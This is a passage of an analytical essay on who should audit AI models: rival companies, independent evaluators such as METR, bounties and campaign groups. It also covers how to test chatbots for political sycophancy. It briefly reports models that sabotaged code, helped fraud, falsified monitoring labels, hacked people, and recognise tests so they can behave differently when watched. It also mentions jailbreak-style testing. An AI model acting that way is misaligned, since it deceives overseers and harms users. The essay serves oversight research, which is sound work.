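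The exercise was much closer to cooperation than to opposition research. OpenAI had designed several of its tests to find faults in its own models. In one test, it sent Claude the same messages its testers had used to get OpenAI's models to ignore their instructions. It had developed almost all of the scheming scenarios by testing them on its own smaller reasoning models. OpenAI acknowledged that these tests might miss weaknesses in other models.

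A tracker studies one candidate until he knows which subjects make her careless. Anthropic came closer to this because one of its AI agents carried out 50 open-ended investigations of each model, with about 100 turns in each, and could follow up on whatever it found.

Cooperation had advantages, including the relaxed safeguards and more candour than any campaign would show. But each company knew that the other was about to publish a report on its models, which gave both a reason to be gentle in their criticism. Two candidates with the same donor have a similar reason to keep quiet about that donor. There is no evidence, though, that either company held anything back.

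### Anthropic cuts off OpenAI's access

On 1 August 2025, less than four weeks before the joint results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. It said OpenAI's staff had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, before the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers to use Claude "to build a competing product or service" (Crouse, 2025, *Claude API Controversy*). OpenAI replied that testing other companies' systems was standard in the industry and helped improve safety.

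The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, citing Wired, reported that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and systematically compared Claude with its own models. The comparisons covered coding, creative writing, and responses to prompts about self-harm, defamation and child sexual abuse material.

Comparisons like these are hard to classify as either safety research or product development. If Claude handled a question about self-harm better than an early version of GPT-5, OpenAI would learn something about the safety of both models and how to make its own product more competitive. A rule against helping competitors could therefore prohibit a lot of legitimate testing.

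Anthropic said it would continue to allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Crouse understood this as a promise to OpenAI in particular, but The Decoder reported that Anthropic had not made clear whether OpenAI would still qualify.

Both companies said the cut-off had nothing to do with their joint tests, according to Techzine. That is plausible, because commercial rivalry is enough to explain it. Anthropic had made a similar decision that June, when it cut off most of Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the coding company. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI".

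Still, the dispute showed that an AI company can decide who examines it, which is a serious weakness in using rivals as auditors. It is as if Hale could ban her opponent's trackers from every public event in the state. Nothing in the arrangement required OpenAI to share its private comparisons either, even if its staff found a dangerous fault in Claude while preparing GPT-5.

### Publishing a rival's scores without being asked

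In November 2025 Anthropic published scores for competitors' models as well as its own, this time without a joint exercise. *Measuring political bias in Claude* tested whether six models gave equally good help to people on opposite sides of American politics.

Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair covered the same issue from opposing political perspectives, such as Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the two answers to each pair. A model would get a low score for even-handedness if it wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other.

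The models did not all run under the same conditions. Some had a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message.

| Model | Developer | Even-handedness | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 94% | Yes |
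| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 66% | Yes |

Anthropic had a commercial reason to look neutral. The Trump administration had introduced new procurement rules, and Fortune (2025) reported that complaints about political bias could become a serious business risk for AI companies. OpenAI had announced a month earlier that its own tests found less political bias in GPT-5 than in any of its previous models (Axios, *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias*, 2025).

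Anthropic published results in which two competitors scored higher than Claude. Its summary described Sonnet 4.5 as "more even-handed than GPT-5", which scored five points lower, but as performing "similarly" to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored three points higher. The report included all of these scores, so readers could judge the wording for themselves.

The system prompts are a bigger problem. Anthropic had recently added instructions to be even-handed to Claude's, and it acknowledged that such prompts can noticeably affect the results. GPT-5 had no system prompt, so its lower score may be partly due to the test conditions. Gemini also had none and still came first, but that doesn't show how much one would have helped GPT-5.

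Anthropic also checked whether Claude was a biased grader by having GPT-5 grade a sample of the answers. The two models agreed 92% of the time on whether a pair was even-handed, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise.

The graders differed most over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a polite, neutral answer that avoided the request, for example by saying only that the issue was complex. Claude marked down pairs containing such answers. Claude's standard seems better to me in principle, since giving one side a vague answer and the other a full one isn't equal treatment. But Llama's very low score depends partly on that standard.

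Eleven days after publication, Anthropic corrected another of its figures, raising the reported share of Sonnet 4.5's responses that acknowledged opposing views from 28% to 35%. The correction moved Sonnet 4.5 from below Grok 4 and Llama 4 on that measure to just above them. The error may well have been an honest mistake, but it shows why outsiders need the data when a company grades its competitors.

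Anthropic released its questions and grading instructions and encouraged others to rerun the test with different settings. It is unclear whether anyone has repeated the full comparison. A useful rerun would test every model with the same system prompt, then with none.

Anthropic's test is better at catching favouritism than sycophancy, and even a perfect score would not show that a model tells everyone the same thing. Anthropic graded one response to each short prompt, so the test would miss a model that gradually adopts a user's opinion. A model could also write equally persuasive essays for both sides while making contradictory factual claims in them.

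### Later tests of rivals' models

Anthropic has continued to test its competitors. Its *Alignment Science Blog* lists an October 2025 study that gave models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI more than 300,000 queries that forced them to choose between competing values. The researchers found thousands of cases where the companies' written rules for their models contradicted themselves or were open to interpretation. That month Anthropic also released Petri, a free tool that uses AI agents to create situations for testing other models. In January 2026 it published an improved version with results for newer models.

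*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, July 2026) describes four kinds of failure in several companies' models when they worked as autonomous agents. The models sabotaged code, helped with fraud, falsified labels meant for monitoring AI and coached whistleblowers. The paper's authors included people from Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

These studies are a little closer to adversarial auditing than the 2025 exercise was, because Anthropic could publish competitors' faults without negotiating a joint report with them. But it included its own models in much of this work and gave its tools away, whereas a campaign would be unlikely to pay trackers to follow its own candidate and then publish the footage. Anthropic stands to gain from its competitors' failures, but also from a reputation for safety research, which would suffer if it only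 found fault with others.

### The agreement that fell through

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies had come close to a more formal arrangement. According to Wallstreetcn's Chinese summary of the article, *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, they and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement earlier in the year. Each company would have tested the other's models for vulnerabilities and potential dangers. They would have had API access to released models but not unreleased ones, and each promised not to keep the other's data.

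Testing only released models would have made the tests far less useful for preventing harm, because the public might have been using a model for weeks before another company found a dangerous fault. The promise about data could also have caused trouble, depending on what it covered. If the testers had to delete a model's answers, they would have struggled to prove a finding that the other company disputed. Tracking groups keep their uncut footage so that they can prove what they found.

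The public doesn't know why the companies didn't complete the deal. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, relied on a podcast's account that they had reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons". He suggested two possible obstacles himself. Testing could reveal trade secrets, and a tester could use a rival model's answers to train a cheaper imitation of it, a practice called distillation.

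Neither explanation is very convincing for this deal. The agreement covered only models that customers could already use, and the promise not to keep data would presumably have ruled out distillation. These worries would be much more serious for unreleased models, which may be why the draft excluded those models.

Legal liability is a more plausible obstacle, though there is no direct evidence for it either. Elon Musk, who proposed a similar scheme, said that "the liability in that case would be enormous" if a company released a model after a rival had raised a red flag. A written warning could become evidence in a lawsuit, so lawyers might advise a company not to invite one, even though the threat of a lawsuit would also give the company a strong reason to fix the fault.

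Some people in the industry still support cross-testing. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called it "the smartest safety idea in months", according to Ehsan. OpenAI also said in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety problems, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported.

Working together also carries a legal risk. That same month, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI under the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain competition. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of agreeing to slow AI development, and that they based their complaint on the companies' public statements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that coordinating on pace would require an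 antitrust waiver, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had said his company wouldn't wait for one.

An agreement to exchange safety tests looks much less like a restraint on competition than an agreement to slow down does. The antitrust risk would grow if the companies also agreed to delay any model that failed, or to keep each other's bad results private. A company that tests a rival on its own initiative avoids this problem because it hasn't agreed to anything. But it gets access as the rival's customer, and the rival can close its account.

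## Do independent auditors have the incentive and the access that rivals have?

An AI company that tests a rival's model usually has only the access that any customer can buy, and some faults can't be found that way. Anthropic, for example, runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. In August 2026 it disclosed that these filters had been off for 133 million chats with contractors over about eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. OpenAI could have tested Claude throughout that time without noticing, because the chats were with Anthropic's contractors, not its customers.

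An independent auditor can see much more if the company lets it in. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates the most advanced AI models. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and nearly the same use of internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic seems very unlikely to offer the same access to a rival such as OpenAI.

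| | Rival AI company | Independent evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Can win customers by exposing a fault | Reputation and concern about AI risk |
| Access | Mostly released models | Sometimes unreleased models, internal documents and staff |
| Funding | Its own revenue | Donations, or fees from the company it examines |
| Freedom to publish | Its own choice, unless it has signed an agreement | The company can often redact, and sometimes veto |
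| Credibility | Readers know it has an interest | Depends on its distance from the company |

### Who decides what evaluators may publish

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) adds that both wanted strict control until at least 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

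Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

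The companies mainly worry that evaluators working inside their offices could carry secrets to competitors. This fear is reasonable, because in early 2026 METR was handling private information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at the same time. METR (2026) also reported two security near-misses that year. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

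One measure under discussion would have company employees watch the evaluators as they work. Another would stop an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This restriction would protect secrets, but it would also make it harder for anyone to notice that one company was much more careless than the rest. Consulting firms that serve both a campaign and a super PAC handle a similar problem by putting a firewall between two teams, which seems a better compromise.

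Neither measure settles what evaluators can publish, because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For instance, details of how Anthropic trained a model would interest a competitor but could also help an outsider judge whether the model was safe.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic publishes reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Its August 2026 report has a section on misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic called the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in February. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that judgment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

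METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the access that METR's embedded team was starting to receive. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto their review but did neither. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but kept all of its conclusions.

METR's reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right about the risk, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because the reviewers trusted the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

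Anthropic had also left some examples out of the public version of its report. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, but doing so had the same effect as selective disclosure, and only someone with the private version could have caught it.

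Readers therefore learned from METR which conclusion the hidden examples supported, but they couldn't tell whether METR had interpreted the examples correctly or given them too much weight. When a candidate disputes a clip, a tracking group can release the uncut recording, but METR had no equivalent to offer.

Two weeks later METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the result of a project with far more access, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers had particular reason to want to see it.

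METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than silent redaction because readers at least know what they are taking on trust.

METR's access also let it expose a misleading phrase. Anthropic wrote in its public August report that AI had sped up the company's work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

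Anthropic could defend its public statement, much as American Bridge could defend each vote it cited against David Perdue. A competitor could not have shown what was wrong with the statement, because the figures were private. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

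### Why an unpaid auditor may still hold back

METR is funded by donations, and by August 2026 it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. METR (2026) described its evaluation of one of Anthropic's models that September as unpaid. Anthropic therefore can't punish METR by cutting a fee, but it can cut METR's access, and METR would struggle to do its job without that.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. The companies had no right to approve the final report, which was an improvement on earlier agreements. But METR acknowledges that any company could have left the project without the public knowing, and that the companies could redact their own private information.

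METR said its need for good relationships with companies had affected which redactions it challenged. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite striking comparisons between the companies, which an opposition researcher would probably have emphasized.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have such ties and that it shares a research centre with some AI company employees. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove those supervisors.

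Gyges is right about the lack of authority, but METR's published work is less deferential than the social ties might suggest. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, it concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the company's claim that the risk was very low. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer to a staff survey as a "no", which is the kind of detail an opposition researcher would look for.

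METR still agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in that case, relying partly on other evidence, as it did in its two reviews of the August report. Anthropic may have been right each time. But these reviews can't show how the arrangement would work if METR concluded that a company was running a catastrophic risk and the company wanted to keep that quiet.

### How Gujarat got its pollution auditors to tell the truth

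An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much an auditor's independence can depend on who hires and pays. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had been required to choose and pay an outside firm to audit them every year. Under the rules, auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

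Factories that reported what they paid for an audit had spent about 24,000 rupees on average, less than a proper audit would usually have cost. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues inferred that auditors often didn't take all the readings (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and included all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. They randomly chose half of them for a new system, which made four changes:

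- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover real measurements and a modest profit.
- Independent engineers made unannounced return visits to check a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate those checks showed them to be.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just within the limit, where they looked believable. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a false pass, which implies a rate of about 6%.

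Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one. This is good evidence that the incentives changed their behaviour, and that the researchers hadn't just happened to assign better auditors to the new system. The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

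Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so their experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They did find some weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own.

Governments could copy much of this for AI. A regulator could assign evaluators by lottery, pay them from a levy on AI companies, and have a second team repeat a fifth of their tests. The donations METR receives already solve part of the payment problem, but Anthropic and OpenAI still choose who examines them.

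The repeat visits would be the hardest part to copy. Two engineers can measure the same waste water a week apart and should get similar numbers, but AI evaluators have no comparable way to measure misalignment. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature because there are no settled ways to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model may also do well on a safety test because it learned to game the test during training.

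Cotra concludes that companies should make the evidence itself public, so that standards don't have to rest on private judgment. If a company won't, a second team could check simpler things, such as whether the company counted its survey answers correctly or whether a benchmark gives the same score when somebody else runs it.

### Do neutral auditors search hard enough?

The best argument for a neutral auditor is that it will also report good news. If a competitor publishes nothing about Claude, readers can't tell whether it found no faults, didn't look, or kept quiet about a fault its own model shares. An auditor that announces its tests in advance and publishes every result removes that doubt. It can also give every company the same test. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* cites Euro NCAP, which has published independent crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Carmakers take part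 voluntarily.

The argument against neutral auditors is that they gain little from finding one more fault. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, an impartial researcher had no reason to look for evidence for both sides, but two partisans each had reason to look for evidence for their own. METR's pre-release assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 gives this worry some support. METR called the assessment preliminary and relied primarily on background research and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. A campaign would not keep a tracker who relied on a questionnaire filled in by the opposing candidate's staff. METR also had ten business days of access to run a small number of its own tests.

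Lack of time and access could explain this just as well as lack of motive. METR's staff and donors also care what it finds, since many presumably support it because they think advanced AI could be dangerous. That gives METR a reason to search hard, but mostly for catastrophic risks. When it announced its $71 million, METR listed plans to study autonomous capabilities, AI that improves itself, monitoring systems and AI incidents. An evaluator with those priorities might never check whether a chatbot gives ranchers and conservationists different accounts of the same water bill.

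### Bounties and campaign groups

A bounty gives outsiders a reason to look for faults. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to defeat a prototype of its safeguards. Four of the 339 participants got through all eight stages, and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

Bounty hunters are paid only after a judge confirms the fault, whereas short sellers can profit from a false accusation before anyone checks it. But the company usually writes the bounty's rules, picks the judge and decides which faults to pay for. If it doesn't want to know whether its model flatters users, it can choose not to pay for examples of flattery.

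The reward may also be too small. Suppose a skilled tester has a 2% chance of finding a fault after a week's work. A $20,000 bounty is worth $400 to her on average, so she will probably do something else. If a competitor could win a $10 million contract by exposing the same fault, the search would be worth $200,000 to that competitor. An independent fund could offer larger rewards and choose which faults to reward, though it would need enough access to verify testers' claims.

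Campaign groups don't need a reward from the company and can publish whatever they like. In August 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns for tighter regulation of technology companies, released a report on how ChatGPT treats teenagers. The group repeatedly sent OpenAI's model 60 prompts about subjects such as self-harm and drugs, and judged 53% of the 1,200 responses harmful.

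The group chose prompts that were likely to cause trouble and decided for itself which answers were harmful. It also ran this part of the test through the API, which may not behave like the app that teenagers use. The 53% is therefore weak evidence of how often ChatGPT harms teenagers. But a single dangerous answer can still be a real fault, and OpenAI could check each one.

Campaigners can also hold a company to its own words, as opposition researchers do with candidates. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, published nine criticisms of Anthropic. One was about a letter to Congress in which the company blamed a misconfiguration for incidents where Claude had hacked people. Anthropic later retreated from the letter.

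In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Amodei defended most of the record but accepted that Anthropic could have handled three of the nine matters better. Amodei also said something would be wrong if a company of its size wasn't "harshly criticized basically every day". Calvin got these admissions without special access to Anthropic. But he could not have found the private estimate behind "not yet by a factor of 2", so campaigners still depend on evaluators to make facts like that public.

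### What the rules require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including how they use outside evaluators, but it does not require them to hire any. In the European Union, companies that sign a voluntary code of practice agree to use independent external evaluators for their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator.

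In 2026, several American companies, including Anthropic, promised to go further and work with independent auditors or evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's own criteria say that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they examine. Yet the first embedded evaluator it named was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and Anthropic is paying for the work.

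Congress could replace these pledges with a legal duty. A draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked in autumn 2026. Mowshowitz described it as a variation on another federal proposal, the Frontier Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He doubted that it was clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

Requiring companies to hire an evaluator would not be enough if they could still choose the evaluator and control its access. Gujarat had required outside audits for more than a decade before the experiment, yet nearly three in ten audits under that law contained a false pass.

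## What would it take to check AI answers the way trackers check candidates?

A tracker may wait months for Hale to mention the water bill in front of two audiences, while someone testing a chatbot can ask about the bill 200 times in an afternoon, half the time posing as a rancher and half as a conservationist. The tracker's other tasks also have counterparts in AI testing, whether the tester works for a rival company, an evaluator or a campaign group.

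| Step | With a candidate | With a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Get access | Find the event and get into the room | Open accounts and pose as different users |
| Record | Film the whole speech | Save every message, with the date, model version and settings |
| Store | Keep footage and event reports for years | Keep the answers, because the developer may withdraw the model |
| Compare | Put two speeches side by side | Compare hundreds of answers to one question |
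| Publish | Release the clip with the full recordings | Release all the answers, including the dull ones |
| Adjudicate | Reporters and voters decide | Nobody clearly has this job |

### Getting into the conversation

Everyone at the ranchers' dinner hears the same speech, but a chatbot answers each user privately. A tester can't listen to a real rancher's conversation, so she has to pose as a rancher, which usually requires an account. Researchers writing for Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, reviewed the policies of seven major AI companies. They point out that a company can restrict testers' accounts, and that many companies also block some of the requests researchers would use to look for faults.

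Her imitation will also be incomplete, because some chatbots store details from earlier conversations and use them to personalise their replies. A real rancher may have spent two years telling his chatbot about his cattle, his debts and his opinion of environmentalists, and the tester's new account has none of that history. She could instead recruit 200 ranchers and 200 conservationists, have each of them put the same question to their own chatbot, and collect the answers. That would be slower, and volunteers may not be typical users, but it would test the answers people actually get.

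### An experiment with 7,500 conversations

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) came close to building a tracker for chatbots. The experiment covered six AI systems and five topics, including abortion, climate change and whether pineapple belongs on pizza. In most of the conversations, a scripted user made small talk and revealed a randomly assigned opinion over seven messages. The user then asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. The experiment included 50 conversations for each combination of system, topic and type of user.

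On abortion, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nearly always took a position. Its answers averaged 8.40 for strongly liberal users and 4.82 for strongly conservative ones, on a scale from 0 (abortion should always be illegal) to 10 (it should always be legal). Google's Gemma 4 refused to take a position in all 900 of its answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 48 of 139 answers to strongly conservative users, but in only about 3% of its answers to everyone else.

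All six systems shifted towards the user's taste in pizza, and none softened its condemnation of Nazism for a user who sympathised with it. On climate change, four systems barely changed their answers, but xAI's Grok 4.3 gave strong sceptics noticeably weaker support for the scientific consensus. Since the same systems agree so readily about pizza, Timoneda concludes that developers can limit how much their systems agree with users on politics.

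These are the AI equivalent of Hale's two speeches, repeated far more times than any tracker could record. But the users revealed their politics within a single conversation, so the results don't show what a chatbot does with two years of stored memories.

### Keeping the answers

Timoneda had also run the abortion script on an older model, Grok 3, in February 2026, five months before testing Grok 4.3. When Grok 3 took a position, it tended to agree with liberals and conservatives alike. Grok 4.3 still agreed with conservatives but no longer agreed with liberals. Counting refusals as neutral would have hidden this change, because it gives the two models similar averages, 5.10 and 4.72.

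xAI no longer lets people query Grok 3, so nobody can repeat the February test. Testers have to keep old answers because they may never be able to question the same model again.

A saved answer is easier to fake than a video, since anyone can type one. A developer could fix this by giving each answer a digital signature, a code that only the developer can produce and anyone can check. Without a signature, a disputed answer is convincing only if other people can get the model to give it again.

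### When the model recognises a test

Hale behaves differently when she spots the tracker, and AI models can do something similar. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) reports that six models leaned left on standard survey questions, as most earlier studies had found. When the researchers asked the models who was probably posing the questions, 94% of the responses named a researcher, a pollster or an academic.

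The researchers then asked the models 500 of the most divisive questions again, adding only that the asker was a conservative Republican. Without that line, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' views than to Republicans' on 70–77% of the questions, and adding it cut the share to 14–43%. Saying the asker was a progressive Democrat had a much smaller effect.

One objection is that the models may have treated "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this may explain part of the shift. But they also asked the models which answer the person wanted to hear, and when no identity was given, the models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time. So the ordinary questionnaire doesn't seem to be neutral either, and an auditor who sends only survey questions learns how a model answers people who seem to be auditors.

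Safety testers worry about a more serious version of this, which they call evaluation awareness. A model that can tell a test from real use might behave well only during the test. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute asked two Claude models after an interaction whether it had been a test. Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests, and its successor, Opus 4.6, 45.5%. But the rate at which the models mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so a tester who relied on such remarks would have thought the problem was shrinking.

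The distinction between tests and ordinary use also shows up inside models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a simple detector trained on the internal activity of six models. Given one test prompt and one ordinary prompt, it picked out the test more than 70% of the time in every model, compared with 50% for guessing. This doesn't prove that the models acted on the difference. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that because of evaluation awareness, outside evaluators need deeper access, including access to models' internal workings, which a rival with a customer account won't get.

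A rival can at least make its questions look ordinary, as the small talk in Timoneda's scripts did. It should also vary the wording, since 50 nearly identical conversations about ranching from one new account would look odd.

### A different opinion or just different words?

Suppose a rancher and a conservationist both ask a chatbot about Hale's water bill. A good adviser would speak to them differently, so a tester has to decide in advance which differences between the answers count as faults.

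| The rancher's answer | The conservationist's answer | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the bill and explains irrigation | Supports the bill and explains fish stocks | Legitimate change of detail |
| The bill would cost you money | The bill would help your group's work | Legitimate, if each asked "How would it affect me?" |
| Supports the bill, after four paragraphs on its faults | Supports the bill, after four paragraphs on its merits | Change of emphasis, which may mislead |
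| Declines to give a view | Supports the bill | Unequal treatment, but no contradiction |
| Lawmakers should reject the bill | Lawmakers should pass the bill | Different opinion |
| The bill cuts farm water by 30% | The bill cuts farm water by 5% | Contradiction about a fact |

Changes of emphasis are the hardest to judge, because people can miss a position stated outright, as many readers of the senators' letters did. A tester could show each answer to people who don't know which user received it and ask whether the chatbot supports the bill. If most readers of the rancher's version say no, the chatbot has misled him, even though both answers contain the same sentence supporting the bill.

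Refusals need to be counted separately, because scoring them as moderate opinions would make Claude's answers on abortion look the same for everyone. In Timoneda's experiment, two AI judges first decided whether an answer took a position, then scored the position if it did. They agreed 93.9% of the time. A human coder checked 700 of the classifications, and 78% of the scores were within a point of each other. The judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were also among the systems being tested, but the main results held using either judge alone.

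Testers should also separate the user's identity from their opinions. A chatbot that changes its answer when a user says "I'm a rancher" may be relying on a stereotype, while one that changes it when a user says "I hate this bill" is probably just agreeing. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment that varies the two separately.

### Could the gap be chance?

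Hale's two promises contradict each other even though she made each only once. A chatbot, however, may give the same person different answers to the same question, because models choose their words partly at random. One pair of conflicting answers therefore shows very little about how a chatbot treats different users.

Suppose a model endorses the water bill in 62 of 100 answers to conservationists and 48 of 100 answers to ranchers. If the type of user made no difference, the best estimate of the endorsement rate would be 110 out of 200, or 55%. The usual test divides the gap between the two groups by the gap that chance typically produces:

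z = (0.62 − 0.48) / √(0.55 × 0.45 × (1/100 + 1/100)) = 0.14 / 0.0704 ≈ 1.99

Researchers conventionally call a result significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96, so this one barely passes. Chance alone would produce a gap this large, in either direction, a little under 5% of the time. If one of the conservationists' answers had gone the other way, z would have been 1.85 and the result would not have been significant.

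The test also assumes that the 100 answers are independent. A tester who asks three times in each conversation can't count every reply as separate evidence, because a model that has just endorsed the bill will tend to do so again.

Larger gaps are much less likely to be due to chance. Törnberg and Schimmel repeated their 500 questions another three times for each model and type of user, using 27,000 more requests. Most questions got the same answer every time. Even where the answers varied most, the variation was only about a fifth of the average shift the conservative line had caused.

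### How to publish ten contradictions that don't exist

Now suppose a rival tests 200 questions on a model that treats ranchers and conservationists exactly alike. Each question has about a 5% chance of producing a significant gap by accident, so the rival should expect

200 × 0.05 = 10

false contradictions. It might get as few as 4 or as many as 16, but it would almost never get none. If the model endorses each policy about half the time, every one of these false contradictions will show a gap of roughly 14 points or more.

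The rival could publish those ten and not mention the other 190. The transcripts would all be real and the calculations correct. The 40,000 answers required would cost $400 at a cent each. Selective disclosure can make a candidate with a mixed record look bad, but here it would produce a scandal about a model with no such fault.

Readers could detect this if they knew how many questions the rival had tried. Chance would produce ten gaps in 200 questions, but ten in 12 would be strong evidence against the AI system. So the rival has to release all its results.

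That isn't enough if the rival can decide afterwards what counted as a test. It could drop the dullest 150 questions as "pilot work", or keep collecting answers on one question until the gap looked significant. So it has to publicly register the questions, types of user, scoring rules and number of answers before it starts. Timoneda did this on 2 July 2026. A dated amendment later raised the number of conversations for each combination from 3 to 50, so readers can see that the plan changed before the main analysis.

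A rival that follows both rules will still find about ten false contradictions. Nobody can tell which they are from the original answers, so another tester has to rerun the tests that found contradictions. If that tester collects 400 new answers from each type of user, a real gap of 14 points will pass the test about 98% of the time. The chance that at least one of ten false gaps will pass again in the same direction is only about one in five. Rerunning with only 100 answers per group would miss a real 14-point gap about half the time.

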